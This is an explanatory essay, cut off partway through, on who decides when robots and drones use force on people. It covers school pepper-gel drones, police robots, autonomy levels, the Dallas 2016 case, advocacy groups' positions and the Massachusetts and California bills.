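# Human control over autonomous systems that use physical force on people

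## What these machines are and how they come to act on a person

A force-applying system is a machine that uses physical force on a person, such as by ramming them, spraying an irritant, giving an electric shock, firing a projectile or throwing a net. Police forces, armies and lately a few American schools have bought or tried such machines. Usually an operator controls the machine with a screen and a joystick. Some manufacturers now advertise models that find the person and act without waiting for an operator, so the debate has become about who should decide when to use force. Some people don't want machines to use force at all. Others accept it as long as a person decides on each use, and others would let the machine decide within limits that people set in advance.

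### Seven steps in a school corridor

Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas (some newspapers call it Mithril Defense), keeps small drones inside a few schools to respond if a child walks down a corridor with a gun. Its director of tactical operations, Khristof Oborski, described the response in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) and to The Colorado Sun (2026). It can be divided into seven steps: detect, identify, judge the threat, warn, choose the force, apply it, and stop.

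A teacher detects the threat and presses an alarm on a phone. The company's staff in Austin then know that something is wrong at the school, but not which person on their screens has the gun. To identify the right child, they use the school's own camera feeds, laid over a three-dimensional replica of the building, and whatever the teacher can tell them through the app. Oborski's team judges the threat mostly by phone, relying on the school's police officer and the local police to confirm that the alarm is real. It also listens to how the caller sounds, taking a frantic teacher as a sign of a real alarm and a casual one as a sign that somebody pressed the button by mistake.

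The operators' next step depends on that judgment. If the child is carrying the gun but hasn't fired, they talk to the child through the drone's two-way radio and try to get him or her to put it down. If the child is already shooting, they go, in Oborski's words, "straight to either kinetic impacts" or pepper gel. The staff choose among lights, siren, gel and ramming second by second. The pilots apply the force by releasing the gel or by steering an aircraft of about a kilogram into the person at up to 60 miles an hour. Someone must also notice when the child has dropped the gun and stop the attack, a step that is easy to forget because demonstrations on mannequins never require it. A pilot can swerve out of a ram until the last instant but can't take back gel that has been released.

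People take all seven steps in this system. Bill King, one of the founders, told Dawn that no artificial intelligence operates the drones and that people find this reassuring. But in principle none of the steps needs a person, and for each there is a product that does at least part of it or is advertised as doing so. *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey of the field as of 2023 by the law scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes patrol robots with facial recognition and others with software that flags a person in a restricted area. A traffic robot in the Chinese city of Hangzhou warns e-bike riders who aren't wearing helmets. Promoters of a robot dog at a Chinese trade fair claim that it fires a net when someone raises a knife, which would cover judging, choosing and applying. Some remote-controlled robots can do part of the stopping step, because they avoid an obstacle even when the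 operator steers straight at it.

### Remote force, supervised autonomy, full autonomy

Remote force is force that a person decides on and triggers from a distance, and that a machine delivers. Under supervised autonomy, the machine selects the person and acts unless a human supervisor stops it. Under full autonomy, the machine selects the person and acts with no human able to step in. The steps fall out like this:

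| Step | Remote force | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Person or machine | Person or machine | Person or machine |
| Identify | Person, perhaps on the machine's suggestion | Machine | Machine |
| Judge the threat | Person, perhaps on the machine's suggestion | Machine | Machine |
| Warn | Person or machine | Machine, or the supervisor by loudspeaker | Machine |
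| Choose the force | Person | Machine, from what people loaded | Machine, from what people loaded |
| Apply it | Person triggers, machine delivers | Machine, unless the supervisor objects | Machine |
| Stop | Person | Supervisor or machine | Machine |

(Detection is open in every column because a police dispatcher can send even a fully autonomous machine to an address. What matters for the definition is who picks out the person on arrival.)

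Remote force and supervised autonomy differ most in what happens when the human does nothing. If the human hesitates, a remote-controlled machine uses no force, but a supervised autonomous machine goes ahead. Likewise, a remote-controlled sprayer that loses its radio link doesn't spray, whereas a supervised machine that loses its link becomes fully autonomous until the link returns, unless its makers built it to halt. Lost links are an ordinary event. The New York police's policy on tactical ground robots, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), lists signal loss alongside stairs and slippery floors among the things that can make a robot fall over.

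A borderline case is a machine that picks out a man in a crowd and asks an operator for permission to spray him. This is still remote force under the definitions above, since the machine doesn't spray until the operator agrees. But the operator may agree within a second or two, and the definitions don't settle how much of a decision that is.

The word "autonomous" also fits a single function better than a whole machine. Isaacs and colleagues describe a range that starts with plain remote control. A little further along, the operator still drives but the robot helps, for instance by closing its gripper on an object. Further still, the operator sends the robot to a place, watches its progress and can override it. At the far end is executive control, a term from the roboticists they follow, in which the operator sets a goal, such as a night patrol, and the robot carries it out. The same robot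 can work at several points on this range in a single shift.

A drone may take off, hold its height and follow a suspect by itself while an officer decides whether to fire. A newspaper would probably call that drone autonomous, but any force from it would still be remote force because the officer decides to use it. Conversely, an officer could drive a robot to a doorway by joystick and leave it to net, by itself, anyone who comes out holding a knife. For human control, who steers the machine matters much less than who or what does the identifying, judging, choosing, applying and stopping.

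### Less-lethal weapons and the rules on police force

Police and school machines mostly apply force with less-lethal weapons, which are meant to stop or hurt a person without killing but can still kill. Sellers and reporters often call these weapons "nonlethal". Justin Marston, the chief executive of Campus Guardian Angel, was more exact when he told The Colorado Sun that "you probably don't die" if his drones hit you.

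The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) is the standard short statement of the rules for police. A UN congress in Havana drew it up as guidance for governments, and it is not a treaty. Three of its ideas recur in every argument about systems that use force.

Necessity means that police may use force only when nothing milder would achieve a lawful aim. Under principle 4, officials must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only if those means fail or hold no promise of working.

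Proportionality means that the harm must not exceed what the threat justifies. Principle 5 ties the force to the seriousness of the offence and to the lawful aim, and adds a duty to keep injury to a minimum. (In the law of war the same word names a different test.)

Precaution is the duty to plan an operation so that it avoids force or does as little harm as possible. The Basic Principles don't use the word, but they include parts of the duty. Under them, governments should equip police with a broad range of means, including protective gear and less-lethal weapons, and should carefully evaluate those weapons to protect uninvolved people.

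The rules for firearms are stricter. Under principle 9, police may fire at people only against grave dangers, mainly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Under principle 10, they must first identify themselves, give a clear warning and allow the person time to heed it, unless doing so would be dangerous or pointless.

These duties apply to different steps. Necessity applies to judging and warning. Using the gel without talking first requires some reason to think that talking would fail, whether a pilot or software makes the decision. Proportionality applies to the choice of force. Precaution applies long before anyone presses an alarm, when people decide what to load on a drone and which buildings to keep it in. Principle 5 also requires getting medical help to the injured person at the earliest possible moment, a duty that comes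 after the last of the seven steps. Unlike an officer at the scene, a pilot in another state can't start helping in person and has to find someone who can.

The Basic Principles apply to officers of the law who exercise police powers, especially arrest and detention. The drone pilots in Austin work for a private company, so it isn't clear that rules like these apply to them.

### Machines that watch

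Most of the robots that police and guards are known to use carry cameras but no equipment for using force on people. In 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones from the roof of their headquarters to emergency calls, and by 2023 the drones had answered more than 16,000, according to Isaacs and colleagues. The drones stream video to an operations centre and to the phones of officers on their way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in 2026 that hundreds of other American departments had since met a requirement for running such programs.

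Bomb-disposal robots and similar machines are the oldest group. They roll on wheels or tracks, most have a gripping arm, and an operator drives them. New York's police have a 70-pound Boston Dynamics robot dog, which they call Digidog, and two tracked robots called PackBot and Avatar. Under the NYPD policy of February 2026, a trained operator stays at the scene and keeps continuous manual control. The department prohibits arming these robots or using them for crowd control, routine patrol or immobilizing a suspect. San Francisco's police had about a dozen ground robots in 2022, when they sought permission to use robots for deadly force in extreme cases. They told Fortune (2022) that the robots had never delivered an explosive and that officers used them to assess bombs and to see in poor visibility. The city granted permission but withdrew it within days, after a public backlash.

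Guard robots have the most complete public record of these machines because Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that investigates the social effects of AI, counted their deployments by contacting contract holders and searching press reports. It found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended by the summer of 2026, according to *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published jointly with 404 Media. More may have ended, since some property owners didn't answer the reporters. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company whose robots patrol by themselves, won the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

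Customers who gave a reason for ending a program cited money or the robots' limited usefulness. Dublin, Ohio, dropped a Knightscope robot that patrolled a downtown park less than ten months into a two-year pilot. It had identified no criminal incident and had led to no ticket or arrest, though the park may have had little crime to detect. San Antonio's airport tried one for a month in 2024 and declined a one-year lease at $21,000, because the robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way, and responded slowly to door alarms. Salem, Oregon, ran three robots from another company, Daxbot, in a parking garage for three months and then had no money to continue. Complaints about the garage have fallen considerably since then, though a police sergeant couldn't tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices were responsible. New York gave no reason for ending its trial in the Times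 Square subway station. Knightscope has since bought a company that supplies human guards.

These were cameras on wheels, so the count is not evidence of how well a robot would use force, but it is some evidence of how well one would handle the steps that come before. A machine that reacts slowly to a door alarm is a poor candidate for deciding that the person behind the door is dangerous. A robot can also hurt someone without a weapon and without anyone deciding to use force. In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a shopping centre rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company apologized for what it called a "freakish accident" and said that the robot had veered away from the child, who then ran backwards into it.

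Hangzhou's traffic robots are a more recent case of the same kind. *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that the city put 15 of them on the streets in May 2026 to direct cars and spot violations, while human officers still handle enforcement. The robot described in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) is 1.88 metres tall, moves on wheels and gives polite warnings, but has no gun and no power to arrest. Of the seven steps, it only detects, identifies and warns.

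### Machines that can use force

Adding an accessory can turn a surveillance machine into one that uses force. Axon, the company that makes the Taser, acquired a maker of drones that can carry what the seller calls a sound distraction system. Isaacs and colleagues report that the system fires a salvo of five shots at 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun. Another American company, Ghost Robotics, has shown a robot dog carrying a firearm. EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on any law. Its evidence is a podcast interview with Adam Bry, the chief executive of the police-drone maker Skydio. In it, Bry took back earlier statements that had led people to think the company would stop the military from arming its drones. He was talking about the military, so applying this to the police is EFF's inference,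 though Skydio sells to a great many police departments.

Remote turrets, such as the one the Israeli army mounted at a checkpoint in Hebron in 2022, hardly move. An operator aims and fires a fixed launcher from a screen. The school drones are highly mobile, but a pilot still triggers everything they do.

Two Chinese products come closest to autonomous force, at least on paper. The RT-G, made by Logon Technology of Shenzhen, is a 125-kilogram ball that rolls over mud, floats on water and carries a net gun, tear gas, grenades and a sound device. It already patrols alongside officers, according to eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026), although the videos that made it famous date from 2024. heise online's *Fighting crime* describes a robot that recognizes wanted people by their faces and then either informs human officers or incapacitates the suspects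 itself. A robot that only informs officers is in effect a face-recognition camera, while one that incapacitates suspects itself would be an example of supervised autonomy if an officer walks beside it with a working stop button, and of full autonomy otherwise.

The other is the AI Patrol Net-launch Robot Dog Pro, which its promoters showed in September 2026 at a police-technology fair in Lianyungang. Tay (2026), in *How to catch a baddie*, reported from the fair that it responds on its own to more than 200 scenarios and fires a net at a person who raises a knife. Zhao (2026), in *Robotic dog plays officer*, saw more modest exhibits there: a bomb robot that a human operated remotely, and drones that take off, patrol and land by themselves while streaming video.

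Trade fair demonstrations are meant to sell, and dropping a net on a volunteer with a prop knife tells a buyer little about how the machine would perform on a street where people carry umbrellas and phones. The American school drones suggest how much a sales description can differ from what has actually happened. In November 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported a pilot with 500 drones at dozens of schools, most of which the company wouldn't name. The following May, Blad (2026) wrote of eight schools that planned to take part. In late July, *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) counted at least nine, five of which Georgia had yet to choose. The drones had worked in simulations but had never been used against a real shooter. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) described reaching a shooter in 15 seconds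 only as the company's aim.

### Who triggered the force in documented cases

In 2023, Isaacs and colleagues described police use of force by robot as rare. In the clear cases, people controlled the robots remotely. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. Around 2022, the ACLU of San Diego, a civil-liberties group, described this as the only deadly use of a robot by American police up to then. Also in 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to take a barricaded man's weapon, which involved stealth more than force. Deputies in Sacramento County did something similar in June 2026, when a pilot wearing goggles flew a drone with a magnet through a cluttered house and lifted a knife from the hand of a man hiding in the garage. In his blog post *Robot Police Officers*, Schneier (2026) called this a small step towards robot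 police. Readers replied that the man's hand doesn't move in the video, and that any real grip would have kept the magnet from taking the knife.

Some cases outside the United States are harder to classify. Police have used robots equipped with pepper spray, tear gas, paintballs and an electric riot-control device, but knowing what a robot carries isn't enough to tell whether a person or the robot fires it.

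The evidence for autonomous force is weaker, consisting of descriptions of the RT-G and the demonstration in Lianyungang. The record above contains no documented use, which would include a date, a place and a person caught in the net. This doesn't show that none has happened, since a police force that tried autonomous force on a real suspect might well not announce it.

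## The case for keeping force out of machines altogether

A person was at the controls in every clear case so far of police using a robot to apply force. Several American civil-liberties groups still want to bar robots and drones from using any force on people, including pepper spray and Tasers, even when an officer aims and triggers the weapon.

Some of the opposition to armed robots is moral. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that a machine crosses a moral line if it selects and attacks people without a human in real control. That objection doesn't apply to a robot with an officer at the trigger. The case against remote force is mostly practical, and it rests on four claims about the United States today:

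1. Oversight of the police is too weak to catch and punish misuse of a new kind of weapon.
2. Robots can misfire, lose their signal or fall to hackers, and their operators see the scene badly.
3. Weapons that police acquire for rare emergencies end up in routine use.
4. Little except manufacturers' promises now stops police from arming robots.

If these claims are right, lawmakers shouldn't wait for the first disaster. But all four describe present conditions, which could change, so they support a temporary ban more strongly than a permanent one.

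### What each group would prohibit

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls for the broadest restrictions. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) proposes a rule against any bodily harm by robots or drones, whether from a rubber bullet, pepper spray or a drone flying into somebody. It also says cities and states shouldn't buy armed machines. These demands apply even to machines that a person controls remotely. EFF argued in an earlier post that police already over-deploy new technology in Black, Latino and immigrant communities and at protests, and would do the same with armed robots. EFF returned to the subject on 30 November, when *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) compared the lack of rules for American police with the lack of rules for autonomous weapons in war.

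The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) initially took a milder position. In 2016, after Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot, it accepted that using robots this way might be appropriate in extraordinary situations where the law already allowed lethal force. It wanted a complete ban only on armed drones, because their speed and mobility make it more tempting to use them far from their operators. It also expected more misuse of robots armed with Tasers or tear gas than of lethal ones, because officers think less is at stake with these weapons and may use them in riots, where aiming is hard. By December 2022 its view had hardened, and it concluded in an essay published by Common Dreams (2022) that the harm from armed police robots would "far outweigh any benefits".

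The Policing Project at New York University wants a moratorium on police use of force by robot. Its model rules would bar police from putting a weapon on a robot for use against a person, physically threatening anyone with a robot, or using any robot or payload in a way reasonably likely to injure someone. The moratorium could last until a task force had studied the machines on the market, set criteria for their safety and accuracy, and decided which safeguards must be in place before police use them this way. The task force would also seek the views of people in the communities where police are most likely to use the machines.

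The words "any robot or payload" matter because a rule against buying armed robots wouldn't have stopped the police in Dallas. The law-review article *Policing Police Robots* recounts that their robot became a weapon only when they added plastic explosive.

### Weak oversight

The Policing Project's first reason for a moratorium is that police departments lack effective oversight and the law shields officers from liability in various ways. Both problems would also apply to force used by robots.

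A police department that exceeds its rules on surveillance drones might also exceed its rules on weapons. California law requires a police department to get its governing body's approval for a written policy on certain kinds of equipment. *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) reports that in two years of regular flights, the city's police have expanded their use of drones beyond the uses documented in their policy and have evaded local and state oversight. EFF is campaigning on the matter, and its complaint concerns surveillance, so this is only indirect evidence about how police would treat rules on weapons.

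The argument from weak oversight applies to every police weapon, yet these groups don't ask officers to give up their pistols until liability law improves. A robot might be easier to supervise than an officer, since its camera can record what the operator saw. The groups therefore need a reason to think robots are worse. The usual one is that officers may use force more readily on someone they see on a screen than on someone in front of them. The Policing Project attributes this worry to opponents of armed robots without endorsing it, and gives the need for more research as its second reason to wait.

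### Misfires, hackers and a poor view

The Policing Project warns that a weapon on a robot can misfire and injure an innocent person, and that outsiders can hack the system. The ACLU said in 2016 that a remote operator lacks the all-round view and intuition of an officer on the spot, and so may use force on the wrong person. Guariglia says that a real school attacker, unlike a mannequin, might shoot at the drone and endanger the children fleeing behind it.

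These worries are reasonable but have little evidence behind them. On hacking, the ACLU cited drones, cars and medical devices, but no police robots. None of the three groups gives a failure rate. Such a rate would be useful only when compared with that of an armed officer in the same situation, since officers also see badly and miss when somebody is shooting at them.

The Policing Project presents, without disputing, the view that robots with less-lethal weapons could save lives, because an officer operating one from a safe distance can try an irritant in a situation where an officer in the doorway might fire a gun. If that is true, some people will die because of a moratorium. The ACLU argued in 2016 that such scenarios are easy to imagine but likely to be rare. American police had not killed anyone else by robot when the Policing Project wrote its framework, which is consistent with the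 ACLU's view. But the record would be the same if suitable emergencies were common and departments had neither the equipment nor the permission to use robots in them.

The Policing Project also warns supporters of police robots that if a department arms one without any rules and hurts someone, the public may turn against all police robots, including those that search for survivors.

### From rare emergencies to routine use

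The ACLU described Dallas as the tip of a pyramid, with a much larger base of situations in which police might consider using a robot but shouldn't. The usual precedent for this kind of expansion is the SWAT team, a heavily armed police unit meant for sieges and hostage-takings. Whitehead, writing for the Rutherford Institute, a civil-liberties group, reports that SWAT-style raids in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 1980 to more than 80,000 a year by 2014. In Maryland, 92 percent of some 8,200 SWAT missions were to carry out search or arrest warrants. The Maryland figure is the stronger evidence because serving warrants is ordinary police work, while the national growth could in principle reflect more emergencies.

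Limits on the weapons can loosen too. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, North Dakota's legislators started with a complete ban on armed drones, but a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute to allow less-lethal weapons. The group also describes a South African company that promoted drones armed with plastic munitions to mining companies facing strikes.

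The reply is that a narrow permission can stay narrow if few people may use it, and San Francisco's police proposed such a permission in 2022. Aaron Peskin, a senior member of the city's Board of Supervisors, had amended a draft equipment policy to bar robots from using force against any person. TechYes' *San francisco police department robots deadly force* (2022) reports that the police crossed out his amendment and wrote in a line that let robots kill suspects. Peskin accepted the change, saying that lethal force might sometimes be the only option. On 29 November the board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3.

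Chief William Scott called such robots a "last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The department had no plans to put guns on them. A robot would carry an explosive charge to break into a building and incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person inside, and only three senior officials could authorize this. Before the vote, EFF had objected that the policy relied on vague words such as "critical" and "exigent", which might let police bring armed robots to a protest. Oakland's police had dropped a similar plan within a week that October, after a public outcry.

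San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force, then banned the practice about a week later, Governing reports. Public anger caused the reversal; no robot had misfired that week. This counts against the claim that oversight is too weak, because the plan failed after a state law had forced the police to ask for permission in public.

Guariglia thinks the city's ban is still too narrow because it covers only deadly force. The department's own classification supports this criticism, since it counted the explosive charge as an intermediate level of force unless it seriously injured or killed someone. If officers mean a blast to stun, they could argue that a ban on deadly force doesn't apply.

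### Promises by manufacturers

In 2022, Axon planned to put Tasers on drones to stop school shootings. Most of the company's ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. Guariglia credits a national backlash for the pause, but Axon could still resume the project.

In the same year six robot makers signed an open letter pledging not to weaponize their products. The law firm Mintz names them in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Boston Dynamics also forbids its customers to arm its robots and, according to the ACLU of Florida, says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does. But the pledge binds only the companies that signed it, and Ghost Robotics, which has shown a robot dog with a firearm, isn't among the six.

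A company can also change its position. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed Skydio among the firms with measures against weaponization, but warned that such measures were only a start without laws to back them. When Skydio's Adam Bry withdrew the company's assurances about military drones in 2026, he called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans. He announced no plan to arm police drones, but his remarks support the 2021 warning, because no law required Skydio to keep its earlier position.

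Even so, the law sets some limits beyond promises. By 2017 Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin had barred police from using armed drones, and Florida followed later that year, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*. The Constitution also restricts police force whatever the weapon, as the ACLU noted in 2016, though courts usually apply it after someone is hurt. The claim that promises are the only limit is therefore overstated for police drones in those states, but closer to the truth for ground robots and private companies. Florida bans armed police drones, for example, but Campus Guardian Angel has still planned a pilot of its pepper-gel drones in Florida schools.

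### Massachusetts bill H.5444

Massachusetts has come closest to replacing the promises with a general law. H.5444, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to make, sell, possess or operate a robotic device that carries a weapon, with at least 18 months in custody for a first offence. The bill defines a "robotic device" as anything that can move or fly and operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, on command or in response to sensors, so the ban covers both remote and autonomous machines. A "weapon" is any device designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or injury, including irritants and kinetic projectiles. A separate clause would forbid using a robot to physically restrain a person.

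The military, the National Guard and defence contractors are exempt, and the attorney general could grant waivers for a few purposes, such as education and entertainment. The police exception is much narrower. Applied to machines of the kinds already described, the text gives these results:

| Use of the machine | Under H.5444 |
| --- | --- |
| A company's drone sprays pepper gel at a school attacker | Crime |
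| A police robot fires a Taser at a suspect | Crime |
| A police robot carries a bomb to a gunman, as in Dallas | Crime |
| A robot nets or pins a person | Crime, for police as well |
| A police robot destroys a suspected bomb | Allowed |
| A police robot blows open a door during an imminent threat to life | Allowed, as destruction of property |
| An unarmed drone rams a person | Unclear |

The bill lists the purposes for which police may operate armed robots, and that list would be pointless if the weapons ban didn't apply to officers. A police lawyer might still argue that it doesn't, because the clause on restraint applies to any person "whether or not acting under color of law", meaning with or without official authority, and the weapons clause lacks those words.

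The list covers disposing of explosives, destroying property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and related testing and training. It doesn't include force against people. Summaries of the bill tend to make this limit unclear. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that police could still use armed robots for "bomb disposal or imminent threats", which sounds like permission to use one on a gunman, but the bill allows only the destruction of property in response to an imminent threat.

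The property exception still leaves a gap. San Francisco's police wanted to use a single explosive charge both to breach a building and to disorient the person inside. Police in Massachusetts could describe the same blast as the destruction of a door. Ramming is a second gap, because a drone that flies into someone may not count as "equipped or mounted with a weapon". The Policing Project's wording would cover both, because it applies to any use likely to injure.

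The bill would let anyone harmed by a violation sue and recover legal fees. Police would have to file quarterly reports of every use of an armed robot, and the state would publish the reports once a year. The bill wouldn't remove officers' existing immunities, but the Policing Project suggests that its task force propose removing them.

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The lone opponent, John Gaskey, didn't speak on it. The margin is weak evidence of agreement about the police, because Michael Day introduced the bill with the examples of a Tennessee man who planned to bomb a substation by drone and an Arizona teenager who planned to attack a Pride parade. A legislator could vote to stop such people without any settled view on police robots. Industry support also helped. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports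 that Boston Dynamics and the drone makers' trade association testified for the Senate's companion bill in 2025. Boston Dynamics' policy chief, Brendan Schulman, had earlier told the ACLU of Massachusetts that makeshift weapons on robots threaten public trust in the technology. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

The Massachusetts Senate took up the ban as an amendment to a $575 million economic development package, which it passed on 23 July. The Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026) summarizes the amendment and mentions only one police use, bomb disposal. The package went back to the House, and the formal session ended on 31 July without a final version. In August the Senate's *2025–2026 Session in Review Highlights* (2026) still listed the package as "In Final Deliberations".

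There is no sign that the ban had become law by early December. Thirteen bills were still in negotiations between the chambers in mid-November, according to *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026), and the House majority leader, Michael Moran, didn't expect the legislature to finish them all. Any bill that hasn't reached Governor Maura Healey when the term ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. Supporters of the robot ban would then have to file it again, as they have in every session since 2017.

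## The case for remote force decided by a person

California's legislature passed its own ban on armed robots in 2024, but the governor vetoed it for a reason that many police officers share. The bill, AB 2681 by the San Diego assemblywoman Akilah Weber, would have outlawed making, modifying, selling, transferring or operating a robot carrying a weapon. The penalties were light, with fines of $100 to $2,000 (CalMatters, *AB 2681*, 2024). The bill exempted defence contractors, academic research and robot competitions, but had no general exception for the police. No legislator voted against it, according to ACLU California Action (2024), though Audacy reported that police groups opposed it at the last minute.

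Newsom (2024), in *AB 2681 Veto Message*, supported Weber's aim but objected that the bill would also prohibit "beneficial law enforcement use". As an example, he wrote that when an armed suspect has barricaded himself in a building, police sometimes send in a remotely operated robot and use less-lethal force to drive him out or to protect officers. Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) noted that this repeats the police lobby's argument almost word for word. The argument may still be right, but Newsom didn't say how many such cases there had been or how they ended. His objection also supports an exception for police better than it supports a veto, because the veto also blocked the bill's limits on private armed robots.

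Newsom's example fits a middle position in this debate, that a machine may deliver force but a person must decide on each use. Politicians and police mostly defend the first claim, that remote force should be allowed, while human-rights lawyers mostly defend the second, that a person must decide. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

### Safety, time and milder weapons

The argument for using force remotely starts with the officer's safety. An officer who sees a man reach into his jacket has perhaps a second to guess whether he is reaching for a gun. An operator watching through a robot's camera can wait to see what the man pulls out, because at worst the operator loses the robot. For the same reason, the operator can try an irritant first, which an officer in the doorway could hardly risk against a gun.

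Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and former United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gives a military version of this argument in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter or a civilian may shoot at once out of fear. A ground robot can move closer and hold its fire unless somebody shoots at it. Heyns was describing an autonomous robot, but a person steering the robot with a joystick could use the same tactic.

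If remote force is milder, police may have a duty to use it. In his 2014 report to the United Nations, Heyns wrote that officials who have less-lethal weapons should use them where appropriate, and that better technology gives them more responsibility for how much force they use. A department with a gas-carrying robot would then find it harder to justify shooting a barricaded man. Heyns also warned that officials may see the label "less lethal" and stop asking whether even less force would be enough.

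Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia wants to test the idea nationally. His De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026 would create a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pilot program for police drones with "non-lethal" weapons such as Tasers. Police would use them in emergencies that put lives at serious risk, such as a shooting or a hostage-taking. SWAT teams could seek FAA permission through a streamlined process, and the drones would have to be American-made. Troy Nehls, a Republican, and Don Davis, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. The Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026) argues that the drones would protect officers, captives, bystanders and the suspect.

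A pilot program is a reasonable way to find out whether that is true. But the senator's summary defines the aircraft by what it carries and does not require a person to decide on each use. A drone that picked its own targets and fired a Taser would fit the definition just as a piloted one would.

### Dallas, 2016

The best-known American use of remote force was lethal. On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, an Army Reserve veteran, opened fire on police at the end of a protest march in central Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded several more. Police cornered him in a building at El Centro College and exchanged fire with him, and then a negotiator talked with him for a long time. Johnson said that he wanted to kill more officers and that he had planted bombs.

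The police chief, David Brown, asked his officers for a way to end the standoff without exposing anyone else to Johnson's gun. They fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot up to a wall near Johnson and detonated the explosive early on 8 July, killing him. Brown said afterwards that the other options would have put officers in grave danger. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

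The Dallas killing meets the demand for a human decision about as fully as any case could. The police knew who Johnson was and what he had done, and they had time to think. The robot only carried the charge. People still argue about whether the killing was necessary. Critics say that Johnson was trapped and the police might have waited longer or tried gas. Defenders say that he was still armed, had already killed five people and might have had bombs. Both arguments are about what Brown and his officers knew and decided, and they would be much the same if a marksman had killed Johnson.

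The case fits the first half of the position less neatly. Distance protected the officers and gave them time, but the police used a bomb to end the siege instead of choosing something milder than a gun. Until the moment of detonation, the Dallas operators could still stop if the suspect raised his hands, just as an officer with a rifle can hold fire. Once they detonated the charge, they couldn't limit its force. Requiring a person to decide doesn't determine what that person may do, so a law allowing remote force would also need to limit the weapons.

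### The school drones of 2026

Campus Guardian Angel's drones are closer to what supporters have in mind. They carry pepper gel instead of bullets, and their pilots in Austin never have to face the gunman in person. Several schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia planned to start the 2026 school year with the drones, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026). *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026) reported on 11 August that Florida was the first state to fund and test such a program. Two weeks later, *3 states are testing out drones* (Martin, 2026) said schools in all three states were still planning to deploy them. By mid-October, Deltona High School in Florida had its drones, and Roebuck called it the first high school to try them.

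The company wants its drones to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, and flying takes up little of that time. CBS News puts their top speed at 50 miles an hour, though some other reports give 60. At 50 miles an hour, a drone would cover more than 300 metres in 15 seconds on a clear path. Corners, doors and fleeing children would slow it down, but most school corridors are much shorter than 300 metres.

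The human steps are harder to fit into the 15 seconds. If the 15 seconds start when a teacher presses the alarm, they have to include finding the right child on the cameras and confirming by phone that the alarm is real. If they start at take-off, the target leaves out the steps where a mistake is most likely. Distance usually gives an operator time to think, but a pilot in Austin has little of it here, even though the pilot is safe, because waiting leaves the children in the corridor in danger.

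ABC11's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) reports critics' worry that the drones could misidentify a threat, and quotes a parent, Kim Carroll, who was uneasy about drones flying around small children under the control of people in Texas. Remote control partly addresses the worry about misidentification, since a pilot can tell a frightened child from an attacker by cues no one thought to program, but it is unclear how well pilots do this under pressure. The company has been testing how the drones work alongside police, but there seem to be no public figures for how often its pilots pick the right person, how often the gel stops a shooter, or how long the response takes from the first alarm. The case for the drones rests mainly on how bad the alternative is, because the only evidence so far comes from simulations. A shooter can kill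 several children before the first officer arrives, and even a drone that only distracts him might save some of them.

### Why a person must decide

The second half of the position is a claim about who may decide, and Heyns gave it its fullest defence. He separated two questions about machines that select people: can they do it, and should they? The first is about accuracy, and the answer may change as the technology improves. The second would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. His answer to it is no, and it has three premises:

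1. Force is justified only if somebody has judged that it is needed against this person, in this situation.
2. Leaving that judgment to a machine's calculation offends human dignity.
3. Someone must be answerable for the force, and nobody can be answerable without some control over it.

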